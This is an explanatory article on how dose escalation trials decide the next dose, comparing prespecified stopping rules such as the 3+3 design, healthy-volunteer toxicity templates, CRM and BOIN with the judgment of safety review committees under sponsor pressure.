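# Prespecified stopping rules and investigator judgment in dose escalation trials

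## What is decided between one dose and the next, and who decides it?

In a dose escalation trial, successive small groups of people, called cohorts, receive rising doses of a drug, often one that no human has taken before. These trials are run early in a drug's development to find out which doses people can tolerate, so that larger trials can then test whether the drug works. After each cohort, the people in charge review what happened and decide whether the next cohort may receive a higher dose.

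A trial's designers can tie the decision about the next dose to a rule in the protocol, the written plan that a regulator and an ethics committee must approve before anyone takes the drug. They can also leave it to the judgment of the doctors and company staff who see the data. The choice matters because a cohort may be only three people, raising the dose too far can injure the next three, and the trial's sponsor usually hopes to continue.

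Most escalation decisions depend on less serious events, such as a fever or an abnormal liver test in one or two people. Catastrophes are rare. In January 2016, one participant in a French trial died and five others went to hospital. RAPS (2016), a professional society for regulatory staff, reported only one other severe incident in about 14,700 phase I trials (the earliest stage of human testing) in the EU since 2005, which had 305,000 participants.

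### From the first dose to the decision

Much of the European procedure comes from the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), which covers first-in-human and other early trials. Under the guideline, each cohort normally starts with sentinel dosing, in which one person receives the drug, either alone or alongside one person on placebo. Staff watch them for a period that depends on how the drug behaves in the body and how uncertain its effects are, then review the data before dosing the rest of the cohort.

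The observation window is the fixed period after dosing in which side effects count towards the decision. In cancer trials it typically runs for 21 to 28 days after the last participant in the cohort receives the drug, according to Kosov, Kloss and Bradley's *Beyond the IDMC* (2026). All three work for a contract research organisation, a firm that runs trials for drug companies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a window of at least one treatment cycle in its draft guidance, *Early-Phase IND Protocol Recommendations for Solid Tumors* (2026), according to The Priority Review's *FDA draft guidance sets out how early-phase solid tumor protocols should handle* (2026). The draft is non-binding and open for comment until January 2027.

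During the window the team looks for dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs), side effects that the protocol defines in advance as severe enough to count against raising the dose. The definition varies from trial to trial. Burnett, Mozgunov and colleagues (2020), in *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*, describe a gastric cancer trial in which a DLT meant either fever with a dangerously low white-cell count or any other toxicity of grade 3 or 4, apart from hair loss. (The grades run from 1, mild, to 5, death.)

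In trials on healthy volunteers the window can be much shorter. The European Medicines Agency gives the example of a protocol that requires at least 48 hours of safety data per person, where a significant event then occurs seven days after dosing. By then the next cohort may already have received the drug. In its guideline, the agency therefore asks reviewers to re-examine every earlier cohort at each meeting, as well as the latest one.

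When the window closes, staff check and summarise the data. The protocol should state who is "evaluable", meaning who has completed enough planned visits to count, and how many evaluable people the reviewers need. Participants who dropped out still belong in the review if they took even one dose, because feeling ill is a common reason for dropping out. Reviewers may sometimes proceed with incomplete measurements of drug levels in the blood, but not if safety data are late.

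A safety review committee then meets, ideally within 72 hours of the data becoming available, as Kosov and colleagues advise. Its members read a detailed narrative for each participant, because they can learn very little from averages over three people. They work from data that staff have cleaned but not verified to the standard of a finished study. If a DLT occurs before the window closes, they can meet at once.

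The meeting can end in six ways, and the European guideline attaches a condition to each.

| Decision | What happens next | Condition in the European guideline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Escalate | The next cohort receives a higher dose | The step stays within the maximum increase that the protocol sets |
| Add participants | More people receive the same dose before anyone considers a higher one | The protocol provides for the extra participants and gives the reason |
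| Repeat | A new cohort receives the same dose | Not acceptable if that dose has met a stopping rule for escalation |
| Reduce | The next cohort receives a lower or intermediate dose | Outside approval may be necessary unless the protocol's criteria already cover the change |
| Halt | Dosing stops while the committee or sponsor investigates | Restart without outside approval only if the review's conclusion falls fully within conditions set beforehand |
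| End | Dosing stops for good | The protocol makes clear that this stop is final and not a pause |

In the gastric cancer trial, one patient at the second dose level had a DLT, so the team added three more patients at that dose. None of the three had a DLT, and the team escalated. At the third level, two patients had DLTs, so the team stopped escalating and recommended the second level for further use.

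### Patients and healthy volunteers

That trial was looking for a maximum tolerated dose (MTD), the highest dose at which the probability of a DLT stays at or near a target. Burnett and colleagues put the usual target at around 20–33%. At 33%, investigators are seeking a dose at which about one patient in three will have a severe side effect.

This sounds harsh, and the reasons for it are partly historical. The FDA traces the practice to chemotherapy. The effect of those drugs rose steeply with the dose, they also acted on healthy tissue, and patients with a deadly disease and few alternatives were willing to accept a lot of toxicity. This reasoning fits newer cancer drugs less well. BioCentury's *Biotechs seek clarity on dose optimization* explains that the benefit of targeted drugs and immunotherapies often reaches a plateau long before they cause dose-limiting toxicities, so the highest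 tolerable dose may add harm without adding benefit. US guidance has therefore moved towards finding the best dose instead of the highest. But escalation still needs a limit, and the 2026 draft keeps both the DLT window and the requirement that the design be fixed in advance.

Healthy volunteers have no disease for the drug to treat, and the European Medicines Agency calls trial designs built on a maximum tolerated dose inappropriate for them. The protocol instead sets a maximum exposure, usually a concentration of the drug in the blood, which should generally stay within the range expected to produce the drug's intended effect. A single serious reaction that the drug may have caused is enough to stop dosing. In a cancer trial, the same reaction might count as one dose-limiting toxicity in a cohort, and the trial might well continue at that dose.

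### Who takes part in the decision

The sponsor is the company or institution responsible for the trial, and it usually owns the drug. It drafts the protocol and must explain how uncertain the drug's effects are and how the trial will handle that uncertainty. The investigator is the doctor who runs the trial at a hospital or clinic and is responsible for the participants' safety. Investigators can make some decisions without the sponsor. In an emergency in a blinded trial, for example, they can find out whether a participant received the drug or the placebo.

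Stopping rules and investigator judgment come together in the safety review committee. Kosov and colleagues note that no definition of such a committee is widely accepted. They describe a typical one as including the sponsor's medical monitor (the physician who follows safety across the trial), a clinical pharmacologist and investigators from the sites that have enrolled participants. They would add one or two independent members, but list these as optional in practice. They call a committee with independent members "semi-independent" and one without them "not independent". The committee's decisions are typically final and take effect immediately, whereas the fully independent committees that oversee large late-stage trials only make recommendations to the sponsor. This account describes customary practice as seen by people who work in the field. It is not a survey, so it doesn't show how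 common each arrangement is.

The European Medicines Agency's guideline states that the protocol should record who sits on the committee, its exact remit, and each member's role and relation to the sponsor. The protocol should also define the sponsor's and investigator's responsibilities in making decisions. The committee must put its conclusions in writing before the trial moves on, and the documents must include quality checks on the data it reviewed. The guideline only advises sponsors to consider including experts from outside the study. It doesn't limit the number of sponsor staff or require even one outsider, so a committee made up mostly of the sponsor's employees would comply, provided the protocol disclosed this.

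The European Medicines Agency's web page *Strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human and early clinical trials* lists the 2017 text, Revision 1, as the current version, so these terms are still in force.

The ethics committee and the regulator do most of their work before the first dose. The ethics committee judges whether the trial treats its participants acceptably, and the regulator assesses the scientific and safety case. FDA slides on US trial applications list dose selection, DLTs, safety monitoring and stopping criteria among the contents. Once dosing starts, both bodies receive reports of serious and unexpected reactions suspected to come from the drug. The regulator can intervene, which in the United States means issuing a clinical hold, an order that delays or suspends a trial. But neither body normally takes part in the meeting where the next dose is chosen.

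Outside reviewers become involved again when the sponsor needs a substantial amendment, the European term for a change to the protocol that requires outside approval before it takes effect. A sponsor needs one to depart from the escalation plan or its decision criteria, to go above the maximum exposure, or to shorten the review time between cohorts. A longer review needs no amendment if the protocol allows for it, and neither does any other change that criteria in the protocol already cover. How often anyone outside the trial has a say therefore depends heavily on how much change the sponsor's protocol already allows.

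### Sponsor pressure and the cost of a stop

It makes sense to define sponsor pressure broadly, as any reason to continue a trial that comes from the interests of the people running it rather than those of participants or future patients. This pressure can exist without anyone giving an order.

Sponsors have an obvious financial interest in keeping a trial going. An early trial used to be a first step towards approval, with the commercial payoff years away, but some early trials now support approval themselves. Kosov and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, trials with dose escalation or expansion cohorts supported US approvals of 36 targeted cancer drugs for 46 uses. One of those drugs, avapritinib, was approved on the results of a phase I trial with 43 participants who had the relevant mutation. When such a small trial can lead to approval, stopping it can mean the sponsor loses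 the product. For a small company with one drug and limited cash, a pause of a few months could be nearly as bad.

Deadlines can put pressure even on people who own no shares. The clinic may have reserved beds, the next cohort may have passed screening, and someone may have promised results by a certain date. The European Medicines Agency evidently had this pressure in mind when it wrote that safety should not give way to the speed of collecting data or to logistics. Governments want speed as well. In its roadmap *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), the US health department (HHS) complains that other countries are designing their regulatory systems to lure early-stage research away.

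In academic trials, the sponsor can be a university or hospital, and the investigator may have invented the treatment, hold a share in its patent, or have spent years arguing that it would work. Such an investigator may want to proceed to the next cohort as much as any company does.

A stop burdens the sponsor immediately. Unless the protocol already covers the circumstances, the sponsor has to submit an amendment justifying both the proposed dose and the continuation of the trial, add safety monitoring where needed, and wait for approval. If the stop was right, it prevented an injury, but nobody can identify that injury afterwards.

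Stopping too readily can also harm participants, at least in trials on patients. Burnett and colleagues warn that slower escalation may leave more patients on doses too low to treat them. The starting dose can be far below the MTD. In a trial of rViscumin, an experimental cancer drug, the first patient received 10 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, and the eventual MTD was 5,600. Ten of the dose levels in between were very well tolerated and presumably useless against the disease. Patients do sometimes benefit from early trials. In a dose escalation study of the lung cancer drug ceritinib, 10 of 19 participants had a partial response. A false alarm can also affect later trials. If it leads the team to settle on too low a dose, those trials may test the drug at a strength that cannot work and wrongly conclude that the drug is ineffective.

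Unlike patients, healthy volunteers lose no treatment when a trial stops. An unnecessary stop harms the sponsor and future patients, while the volunteers bear the physical risk if the trial continues unnecessarily. That is a good reason for stricter rules in their trials, however good anyone's judgment is.

### Between a binding rule and free judgment

Protocols differ in how much discretion they leave over the next dose. Some fix the next step for every possible result, and nobody at the meeting can change it. Others name a committee and a range of doses and leave the rest to the committee's discretion. Between these extremes, some protocols set a rule and allow the committee to be more cautious than the rule, but not less cautious.

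Most trials fall between these extremes. The European guideline encourages this by calling for both unambiguous stopping rules that halt dosing immediately and a review of all the data before each dose increase. Trials that use a statistical model also tend to fall in between. In the rViscumin trial, the model recommended doses after the first DLT, but the clinicians and the trial's steering committee made the final decision.

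It can be hard to tell from a protocol how far a trial's dose decisions follow set rules and how far they rest on investigator judgment. *SPIRIT-DEFINE explanation and elaboration* (Ursino, Villacampa and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 106 early dose-finding trials. Fewer than 40% of the protocols set out dose transition pathways, which show in advance which results lead to which dose, and fewer than 40% defined which participants' data would count in the escalation analysis. Omitting the pathways may be harmless, because a short counting rule needs no chart. Failing to define whose data count is harder to excuse, since even a strict limit on DLTs can be disputed if nobody has decided beforehand whose DLTs to include.

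## How do counting rules decide, and how often do they err?

Among the rules that fix the next dose by counting DLTs, cancer trials use the 3+3 design most. Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, trace it to a book chapter that came out of a clinical pharmacology course in Brussels in May 1972. Several variants have appeared since. In the common one, the team raises the dose after no DLTs in three patients or one in six:

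1. Treat three patients at the current dose and wait for the observation window to close.
2. If none of them has a DLT, give the next three patients the next dose up.
3. If two or three of them have a DLT, stop escalating.
4. If exactly one has a DLT, treat three more patients at the same dose. If all three get through without a DLT, the count is one in six and the team escalates. If any of them has one, the team stops.

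The team must then choose an MTD. Some protocols use the dose at which the trial stopped, and others use the dose below it. Rubinstein and Simon, in *Phase I Clinical Trial Design*, describe a stricter version from the US National Cancer Institute. The lower dose is only a tentative MTD until six patients have taken it and fewer than two have had a DLT. If only three patients took that dose during escalation, the team treats three more at that dose. The gastric cancer trial already had six patients at the second dose, so the team could recommend it immediately.

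*An Executable Specification of Oncology Dose-Escalation Protocols with Prolog* (2024) quotes a definition of the MTD as a dose at which 0% to 17% of six patients had a DLT, when 33% to 67% had one at the next dose up. These are percentages of the patients observed, and the true probabilities of a DLT can be very different.

Investigators choose the dose levels before applying the rule. Traditionally, they start at a tenth of the dose that kills 10% of mice, adjusted for body surface area, or lower if results in dogs warrant it. They then raise the dose by 100%, 67%, 50%, and 40%, and by 33% at each later step. Rubinstein and Simon admit that the mouse dose often fails to predict the human MTD correctly; if it did, a trial would need only five or six steps to reach the MTD.

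### The chance of escalating past a given dose

Suppose every patient at a dose has the same probability $p$ of a DLT, independently of the others. The team can escalate in two ways.

- None of the first three patients has a DLT. The probability of this is $(1-p)^3$.
- Exactly one of the first three has a DLT, which has probability $3p(1-p)^2$ because it could be any of the three, and then none of the next three does, which has probability $(1-p)^3$. Multiplied together, these give $3p(1-p)^5$.

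The two cases cannot both happen, so the chance of escalating is their sum:

$$P(\text{escalate}) = (1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^5$$

| True DLT probability at the dose | Chance that the team escalates | Chance that the team stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 91% | 9% |
| 20% | 71% | 29% |
| 30% | 49% | 51% |
| 40% | 31% | 69% |
| 50% | 17% | 83% |
| 60% | 8% | 92% |

An ideal rule would pass every dose below the target and reject every dose above it. Under the 3+3 design, the chance of escalating instead falls gradually as toxicity rises. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) derives this probability from the same two cases and notes that it is still close to one half when 30% of patients would have a DLT. A dose with a DLT probability of exactly 25% is well within the usual target range, but by the formula, the team will reject it as too toxic 40% of the time.

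Rubinstein and Simon present the same numbers more favourably. They stress that the rule has a 91% chance of not halting at doses with a DLT probability below 10%, and a 92% chance of not going beyond doses where that probability exceeds 60%. Both figures are right, but they describe the easy cases. The rule is much less reliable between 10% and 60%, where a team most needs help.

### What the errors mean for patients

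When a team escalates past a dose that is already too toxic, the next cohort receives an even more toxic one. If 40% of patients would have a DLT at the current dose and 50% at the next, the team will escalate 31% of the time, and the three patients who then receive the higher dose can expect one or two DLTs between them. The chance of escalating past both doses is only about 5%, so the rule is reasonably good at preventing a long run of bad decisions, even though it often permits one.

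The opposite error is stopping at too low a dose, which leaves patients in later trials undertreated, and it becomes more likely with each dose tested. If a protocol lists five doses that each have a 10% DLT probability, the trial has a 9% chance of stopping at each dose it reaches and a 39% chance of stopping at one of the five. A sponsor that adds low doses out of caution therefore makes the trial more likely to stop too low.

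The choice of MTD is somewhat more accurate than any single step, because the trial approaches it from below and may return to check it. Rubinstein and Simon report, partly from simulations with many dose-toxicity curves, that about 85–90% of trials end with an MTD whose true DLT probability is roughly 10–45%. That is a very wide range to call a success, since at its upper end nearly half of the patients in the next trial would have a severe side effect.

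*Some notable properties of the standard oncology phase I design* (2008) calculates the worst case, in which toxicity jumps to some level and stays there at all higher doses. If that level is 40%, the chance of picking an MTD at least that toxic is 25%. If it is 30%, the chance is 45%. These are upper limits, and the chance would be lower in a trial with a steeper toxicity curve.

Counting rules err mainly because they rely on so few patients. Jaki and colleagues calculate that after one DLT in three patients, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate (roughly, the range of rates that fit the result) runs from 0.8% to 90.6%. After two DLTs in six patients, it still runs from 4.3% to 77.7%. If none of three patients has a DLT, a team can conclude with 90% confidence only that the true probability is below 55%. With so little data, any rule would be unreliable, and so would the judgment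 of a committee of experienced doctors.

### What the count leaves out

Other criticisms concern the design itself, which makes poor use of its data because the team considers only the results at the current dose. Suppose one trial had one DLT among six patients at each of the last two doses, and another has had no DLTs. If three patients at the next dose in each trial have no DLT, both teams escalate, although the first has much more reason to hesitate.

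The design also has no explicit target. A protocol can state that it seeks the dose at which 25% of patients have a DLT, but the counting steps would be the same if it stated 20% or 33%. *Stochastic Approximation and Modern Model-Based Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (2010) puts the percentage that investigators actually seek between 16% and 25%, lower than the 33% that earlier work had suggested. Rubinstein and Simon note that the DLT rate at the chosen dose depends partly on how toxic the other doses on the list are.

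A third complaint is that the 3+3 design is slow. Jaki and colleagues cite a comparison in which only 35% of patients in 3+3 trials received the best dose, while 55% did under designs that use a statistical model.

Trials can easily avoid some of this slowness and still use counting rules. In the accelerated titration designs developed by Simon and colleagues, the trial starts with one patient per dose. The dose rises by 40% at a time, or by two such steps at once, which roughly doubles it. This fast phase ends at the first DLT or the second moderate side effect. The team then expands the current cohort to three patients and continues much as in a 3+3 trial. Fewer patients receive very low doses, but the team has data from only one person at each of those doses.

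The standard count also covers only the first course of treatment, so it can miss harm that builds up over months. Simon and colleagues fitted a model to data from 20 phase I trials and found evidence of such harm in three. This is some reassurance about counting only the first course, but 20 trials is a small sample, and patients often stay on newer drugs for much longer than on chemotherapy.

### Rules for healthy volunteers

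Few teams outside cancer trials use the 3+3 design. Protocols for healthy volunteers instead set limits on adverse reactions, which are adverse events that the drug at least possibly caused.

The limits depend on the terms "severe" and "serious." "Severe" describes how intense a reaction is, while "serious" describes its consequences, such as death, danger to life, a hospital stay or lasting disability. A severe headache that passes at home is therefore not serious, but a moderate reaction is if the volunteer is admitted to hospital for it.

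In healthy volunteers, the "unambiguous stopping rules" that the European Medicines Agency asks for must halt dosing in at least two situations:

- one person has a serious adverse reaction;
- two people in the same cohort have severe adverse reactions that are not serious, even if the reactions affect different organs.

The agency is less prescriptive about moderate reactions. It says sponsors should consider criteria that account for how many people have them, whether one person has several at once, and whether similar drugs have caused problems. It also advises looking at changes from each volunteer's starting values, since a laboratory result can worsen substantially and still be within the normal range. The limit on drug exposure applies to the highest level in any one person in the cohort, not to the cohort average.

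Small cohorts also weaken these criteria. Suppose six volunteers receive a dose that causes a serious reaction in one person in ten. There is a 53% chance that none of the six has a serious reaction and the rule is not triggered. If the dose causes severe but non-serious reactions in one person in five, the chance of fewer than two among six people is 66%. Sponsors therefore also need the other precautions, such as the exposure limit and sentinel dosing, and a rule for moderate reactions, which may give an earlier warning.

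The protocol must define stopping rules for the individual, the cohort, each escalation, the move to the next part of the trial, and the trial as a whole. *Who is a ‘healthy subject’?*, a consensus document on healthy-volunteer trials, also calls for rules for the person, the cohort and the trial. It is difficult to write these rules so that a doctor can apply them on a ward shortly before the next dose is due.

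Doctors at Richmond Pharmacology, a British clinical trials unit, have produced a one-page template for responding to reactions during a trial. The team first decides whether the volunteer who had the reaction may receive further doses, then whether the rest of the cohort may, and finally whether the study may move to higher doses or later parts. These decisions depend on how bad the reaction is, how many people have had one, and whether it shows signs of subsiding.

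| Reaction | The person affected | The rest of the cohort | The study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | No action | No action | No action |
| Moderate, subsiding | Investigator decides | Dosing stops at three people with reactions in the same organ system, or four people in total | No higher doses once the cohort has stopped |
| Moderate, not subsiding | Investigator decides | Dosing stops at two people | No higher doses once the cohort has stopped |
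| Severe but not serious | No more doses | Dosing stops at two people, or at one if the reaction is not subsiding | No higher doses once the cohort has stopped |
| Serious but not life-threatening | No more doses | Dosing stops at one person | No higher doses |
| Life-threatening or fatal | No more doses | Dosing stops at one person | All dosing stops, including at lower doses |

Once a cohort has stopped, the sponsor needs a substantial amendment to resume it or raise the dose. Groups on lower doses may continue unless the reaction was life-threatening or fatal. The template is stricter than the European minimum in one respect, because a single severe reaction that isn't subsiding is enough to stop the cohort.

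The team counts the volunteers who react, not the total number of reactions. Three moderate reactions in one volunteer may only mean that this volunteer is sensitive, whereas the same reaction in three volunteers suggests that the drug is the cause. The threshold is lower for reactions in one organ system because three volunteers with upset stomachs are stronger evidence of a drug effect than one with a headache, one with a rash and one with an upset stomach.

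The doctors have used the same thresholds for cohorts of 4, 6, 8 and 12 people because they consider three similar reactions enough to show a trend. This makes the rule much more sensitive in large cohorts. If a dose causes a particular moderate reaction in 20% of people, the chance of reaching three cases is about 3% among four people who take the drug and 44% among twelve. A unit that mostly runs small cohorts might want a lower threshold.

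Teams can adapt the template to the drug. In one trial, some volunteers received magnesium sulphate, which was expected to reach toxic levels. Even mild signs of magnesium poisoning, if confirmed by a blood test, were therefore enough to withdraw a volunteer. A protocol for a new opioid painkiller, by contrast, might exempt nausea and constipation up to a stated severity, because opioids are known to cause them.

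The template still leaves some decisions to judgment. The investigator decides whether a volunteer with a moderate reaction should continue, and someone must grade each reaction and decide whether it is subsiding and whether the drug may have caused it. A doctor may also stop dosing when the template would allow it, but can't override a stop the template requires. The British regulator has approved the template or adapted versions of it for the unit's early trials since 2016, but that approval doesn't show how many dangerous doses the rules catch or how many harmless ones they stop.

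### How common the 3+3 design remains

Statisticians have criticised the 3+3 design for decades, but most dose escalation trials in cancer still use it. *Evolving or immutable* (Stockton, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) reviewed published trials in solid tumours. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024) covered a later period and was not limited to solid tumours. *Assessing the reporting quality of early phase dose-finding trial protocols* (Villacampa, Patel and colleagues, 2023) examined the protocols themselves.

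| Review | Sample | Dates | Share using 3+3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stockton and colleagues | 353 solid-tumour trials with dose escalation | Began enrolling 2010–2020 | 80.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Oncology trials, 218 of them with dose escalation | Published 2020–2022 | 74% |
| Villacampa and colleagues | 58 oncology protocols | Posted January 2017 to February 2023 | 65.5% |
| Villacampa and colleagues | 48 protocols outside oncology | Posted January 2017 to February 2023 | 8.3% |

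The share is probably falling. Jaki and colleagues give 96.7% for trials published in 2007 and 2008, though Stockton and colleagues give the same figure for 1991–2006, so its date is uncertain. Li and colleagues compare their 74% with 88% in an earlier review. But the samples in the table overlap in time and differ in kind, so the drop from 80.5% to 65.5% can't be treated as a measured trend. Published trials are also an imperfect sample, because many trials with disappointing results never appear in journals. All three reviews stop by early 2023, too soon to show much effect from Project Optimus, the FDA's 2021 initiative to reform how sponsors choose cancer doses.

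A hospital without a statistician can use the 3+3 design immediately, and Jaki and colleagues suggest that its simplicity may be the only reason it has lasted. They conclude that counting rules of this kind cannot be recommended. Burnett and colleagues call them "seriously flawed", but grant that the 3+3 design takes no time to prepare.

Defenders of the design also cite experience, which supports it less than it seems to. Stockton and colleagues credit the design with low rates of treatment-related death, and Li and colleagues write that it has functioned well in the real world. But nobody knows the true DLT probabilities in a real trial, so a team that chose the wrong dose may never find out. Also, 48% of the escalation trials that Li and colleagues reviewed never reached an MTD. In many of them, the rule may never have had to stop an escalation, so these trials provide little evidence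 of how well it would have done so.

The better defence of a counting rule is that anyone can check whether it was followed. Given the number of patients treated and the number with DLTs, a nurse, an ethics committee member or a journalist can work out what the rule required next, without software or special training. If two of six patients had DLTs, a sponsor that wants to continue cannot claim that the rule allowed it. But this check cannot settle a dispute about whether a side effect should have counted as a DLT.

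Outsiders have a much harder time learning how often the rule itself leads to the wrong decision. Villacampa and colleagues found that only 15.4% of protocols adequately reported their design's operating characteristics, meaning how often the design would be expected to choose correctly or expose patients to too much of the drug. For a single step of the 3+3 design, outsiders can calculate this in a minute with the formula above and a calculator.

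## How do model-based designs decide, and where does judgment enter them?

Model-based designs address two weaknesses of the 3+3 design: it has no explicit target, and it doesn't use results from other doses. The team states its target before the trial. A statistical model then uses the results from every patient so far to estimate the DLT probability at every dose, including doses nobody has taken yet.

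The best-known model-based design is the continual reassessment method (CRM), which dates from 1990. Model-based designs of any kind guided 1.6% of phase I trials published between 1991 and 2006 and 5.4% of those published between 2008 and 2014, according to reviews cited in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019).

### From guesses to a recommended dose

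Before a CRM trial starts, clinicians guess the probability of a DLT at each dose. These guesses, called the skeleton, must rise with the dose. The dose whose guess is closest to the target probability is the team's first estimate of the MTD.

A formula then links the doses, so that results at one dose change the estimates for all of them. In the power model, one of the simplest versions, $g_i$ is the guess for dose $i$ and the DLT probability is

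$$p_i = g_i^{\,a}$$

If $a$ is 1, the guesses were right. A larger $a$ lowers the probability at every dose, and a smaller $a$ raises it. Nobody knows the true value of $a$, so the team starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over its possible values, and revises it after each cohort using Bayes' rule. The rule shifts weight toward values of $a$ that make the observed results more likely.

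Sweeting, Mander and Sabin (2013), in *bcrm*, a paper about software for these designs, use a fictitious trial with seven doses, a 30% target and cohorts of three. Their prior for $a$ has the density $e^{-a}$, which has a mean of 1. The first cohort receives 5 mg, where the investigator guessed a DLT probability of 5%. If $y$ of the three patients have a DLT, the revised distribution of $a$ is proportional to

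$$e^{-a}\,(0.05^{a})^{y}\,(1-0.05^{a})^{3-y}$$

The mean of $a$ is now 1.49 if there were no DLTs, 0.49 if there was one and 0.24 if there were two. Putting each mean back into the power model gives a new estimate for every dose.

| Dose | Guess before the trial | Estimate after 0 DLTs in 3 | Estimate after 1 DLT in 3 | Estimate after 2 DLTs in 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 mg | 5% | 1% | 23% | 48% |
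| 10 mg | 10% | 3% | 32% | 57% |
| 15 mg | 20% | 9% | 45% | 68% |
| 25 mg | 30% | 17% | 55% | 75% |
| 40 mg | 35% | 21% | 60% | 77% |
| 50 mg | 40% | 25% | 64% | 80% |
| 60 mg | 45% | 30% | 67% | 82% |

The usual CRM rule is to give the next cohort the dose whose estimated DLT risk is closest to the target. After three patients take the lowest dose, 5 mg, without a DLT, the rule selects 60 mg, the highest dose and twelve times what anyone has taken. The model has only one adjustable number, so the absence of DLTs at 5 mg lowers the estimated risk at every dose. By default, Sweeting and colleagues' software prevents skipping untested doses, so the next cohort would receive 10 mg unless the user turned that limit off.

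After one DLT in three, the dose with an estimated risk closest to the target is again 10 mg, although a 3+3 team would stay at 5 mg. Under a more cautious rule described by Wheeler and colleagues, the team would pick the closest dose that doesn't exceed the target, which here is 5 mg. After two DLTs, every estimate is far above the target, but 5 mg is still the closest, so the protocol needs a separate rule for stopping. Wheeler and colleagues suggest, for example, stopping if there is at least a 90% chance that the lowest dose exceeds the target. Here the chance is 84%, so the trial would continue at 5 mg, whereas the 3+3 design would have stopped it.

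These results look strange partly because they rest on three patients and a weak prior. As data accumulate, the estimate near the MTD becomes reliable even if the curve is wrong elsewhere. Some teams use a two-parameter model, which lets the steepness of the curve change as well as its height. Results at low doses then have less influence on the estimates at high ones, but the model may take longer to find the MTD and can become unstable if most patients receive the same dose. Sweeting and colleagues warn that the prior dominates a two-parameter model's estimates for doses nobody has taken, and this applies to one-parameter models too.

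### Limits on the chance of an overdose

An estimated toxicity rate of 30% is much more likely to be badly wrong if it comes from three patients than if it comes from thirty. *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2010) presents a design that takes this uncertainty into account. The team chooses a dose whose probability of exceeding the MTD matches a limit set below one half, rather than the dose with the best estimate.

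Many trials use the same idea to rule out doses. In *A Phase Ib, open-label, dose-finding study of alpelisib in combination with paclitaxel*, the model could recommend a dose only if there was less than a 25% chance that its true DLT rate was above 35%. In the fictitious trial, this limit rules out 60 mg after three patients without a DLT, because the chance that its DLT rate exceeds 35% is 54%. The highest dose it allows is 15 mg, where that chance is 19%.

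After one DLT in three patients, however, even 5 mg fails the test because its chance of being too toxic is 38%. The trial would have to stop, while a 3+3 team would treat three more patients. If the prior is weak, a limit meant to prevent unsafe dose increases can end a trial on very little evidence. Teams need to check for this before the trial and adjust the prior or the limit.

Other limits don't use probabilities, so anyone can check them without running the model. *Practical implementation of the partial ordering continual reassessment method*, which tested combinations of two drugs and several schedules, used two such limits alongside an overdose limit in its model. It barred any step that more than doubled the dose of the newer drug, and any increase in the dose of either drug after a cohort with a DLT.

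### A design that fits in a table

The Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN) keeps an explicit target but can be used without a computer at the meeting. In *Bayesian Optimal Interval Design*, Yuan, Hess and colleagues (2016) explain that the team divides the number of patients with DLTs at the current dose by the number treated at that dose, then compares the result with two fixed boundaries. For a 30% target, the team escalates if the result is at or below 0.236, reduces the dose if it is at or above 0.358 (0.359 with different rounding), and otherwise stays at the same dose.

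Each boundary is the observed DLT rate that fits two possible true rates equally well. Those true rates are 18% and 30% at the lower boundary, 0.236, and 30% and 42% at the upper boundary. An observed rate below 0.236 fits a clearly tolerable dose, with a true rate of 18%, better than a dose at the 30% target.

In BOIN trials, the team also abandons a dose and all higher ones if the probability that its true DLT rate is above the target exceeds 0.95. Suppose the target is 30% and the team treats every DLT rate as equally likely at the start. After three DLTs in three patients, the probability that the rate is above 30% is $1-0.3^4$, or 0.99, so the team abandons the dose. After two in three, the probability is 0.92, so the team reduces the dose but may return to it later.

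| Patients treated at the dose | Escalate | Stay | Reduce, may return | Reduce and remove the dose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 DLTs | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
| 9 | 0 to 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
| 12 | 0 to 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 | 7 or more |

After three patients, BOIN leads to the same decision as the 3+3 design, except that two DLTs don't permanently end escalation. The designs differ more after two DLTs in six patients. A 3+3 team stops escalating, while a BOIN team treats another cohort at the same dose because the observed DLT rate of 0.333 lies between the boundaries.

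Whether that is better depends on the true DLT rate at the dose. If the rate is exactly 30%, there is a 19% chance that each of the first two cohorts at the dose has one DLT, in which case the 3+3 team rejects a dose that is on target. If the rate is 50%, the chance of the same result is 14%, and the BOIN team then exposes three more patients to a dose that is much too toxic.

BOIN also works better than the 3+3 design when some patients can't be evaluated. The 3+3 design has no instruction for five evaluable patients, but a BOIN team with one DLT in five compares the observed rate of 0.20 with the boundaries and escalates. Yuan and colleagues work through a hypothetical trial in which this happens. It ends with five DLTs among 17 evaluable patients at the fourth dose, which the team selects as the MTD. A 3+3 team would have stopped earlier and chosen the third dose. Because the trial is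 hypothetical, it shows how the rules differ but not which of the two doses patients would have tolerated better.

During the trial, BOIN uses only the results at the current dose, as the 3+3 design does. The team combines information across doses only when it selects the MTD, using a method that keeps the estimated DLT rates from falling as the dose rises.

### Accuracy in simulations and in real trials

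Most evidence on accuracy comes from simulation. A statistician sets the true DLT probability at each dose, simulates thousands of trials under each design and counts how often each design finds the right dose. Wheeler and colleagues cite several such studies in which the CRM was more likely than the 3+3 design to identify the correct MTD and treated more patients at doses close to it.

Yuan and colleagues tested BOIN with 16 sets of true toxicity probabilities for each of four target toxicity rates, simulating 10,000 trials for each set. The trials had five doses and at most 30 patients. BOIN generally selected the correct MTD more often than the 3+3 design and treated more patients at that dose. But BOIN's developers chose the scenarios, and they ran BOIN one patient at a time, which few real trials have time to do. Because this generally improves a design's accuracy, BOIN's advantage may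 be smaller in trials that use cohorts of three.

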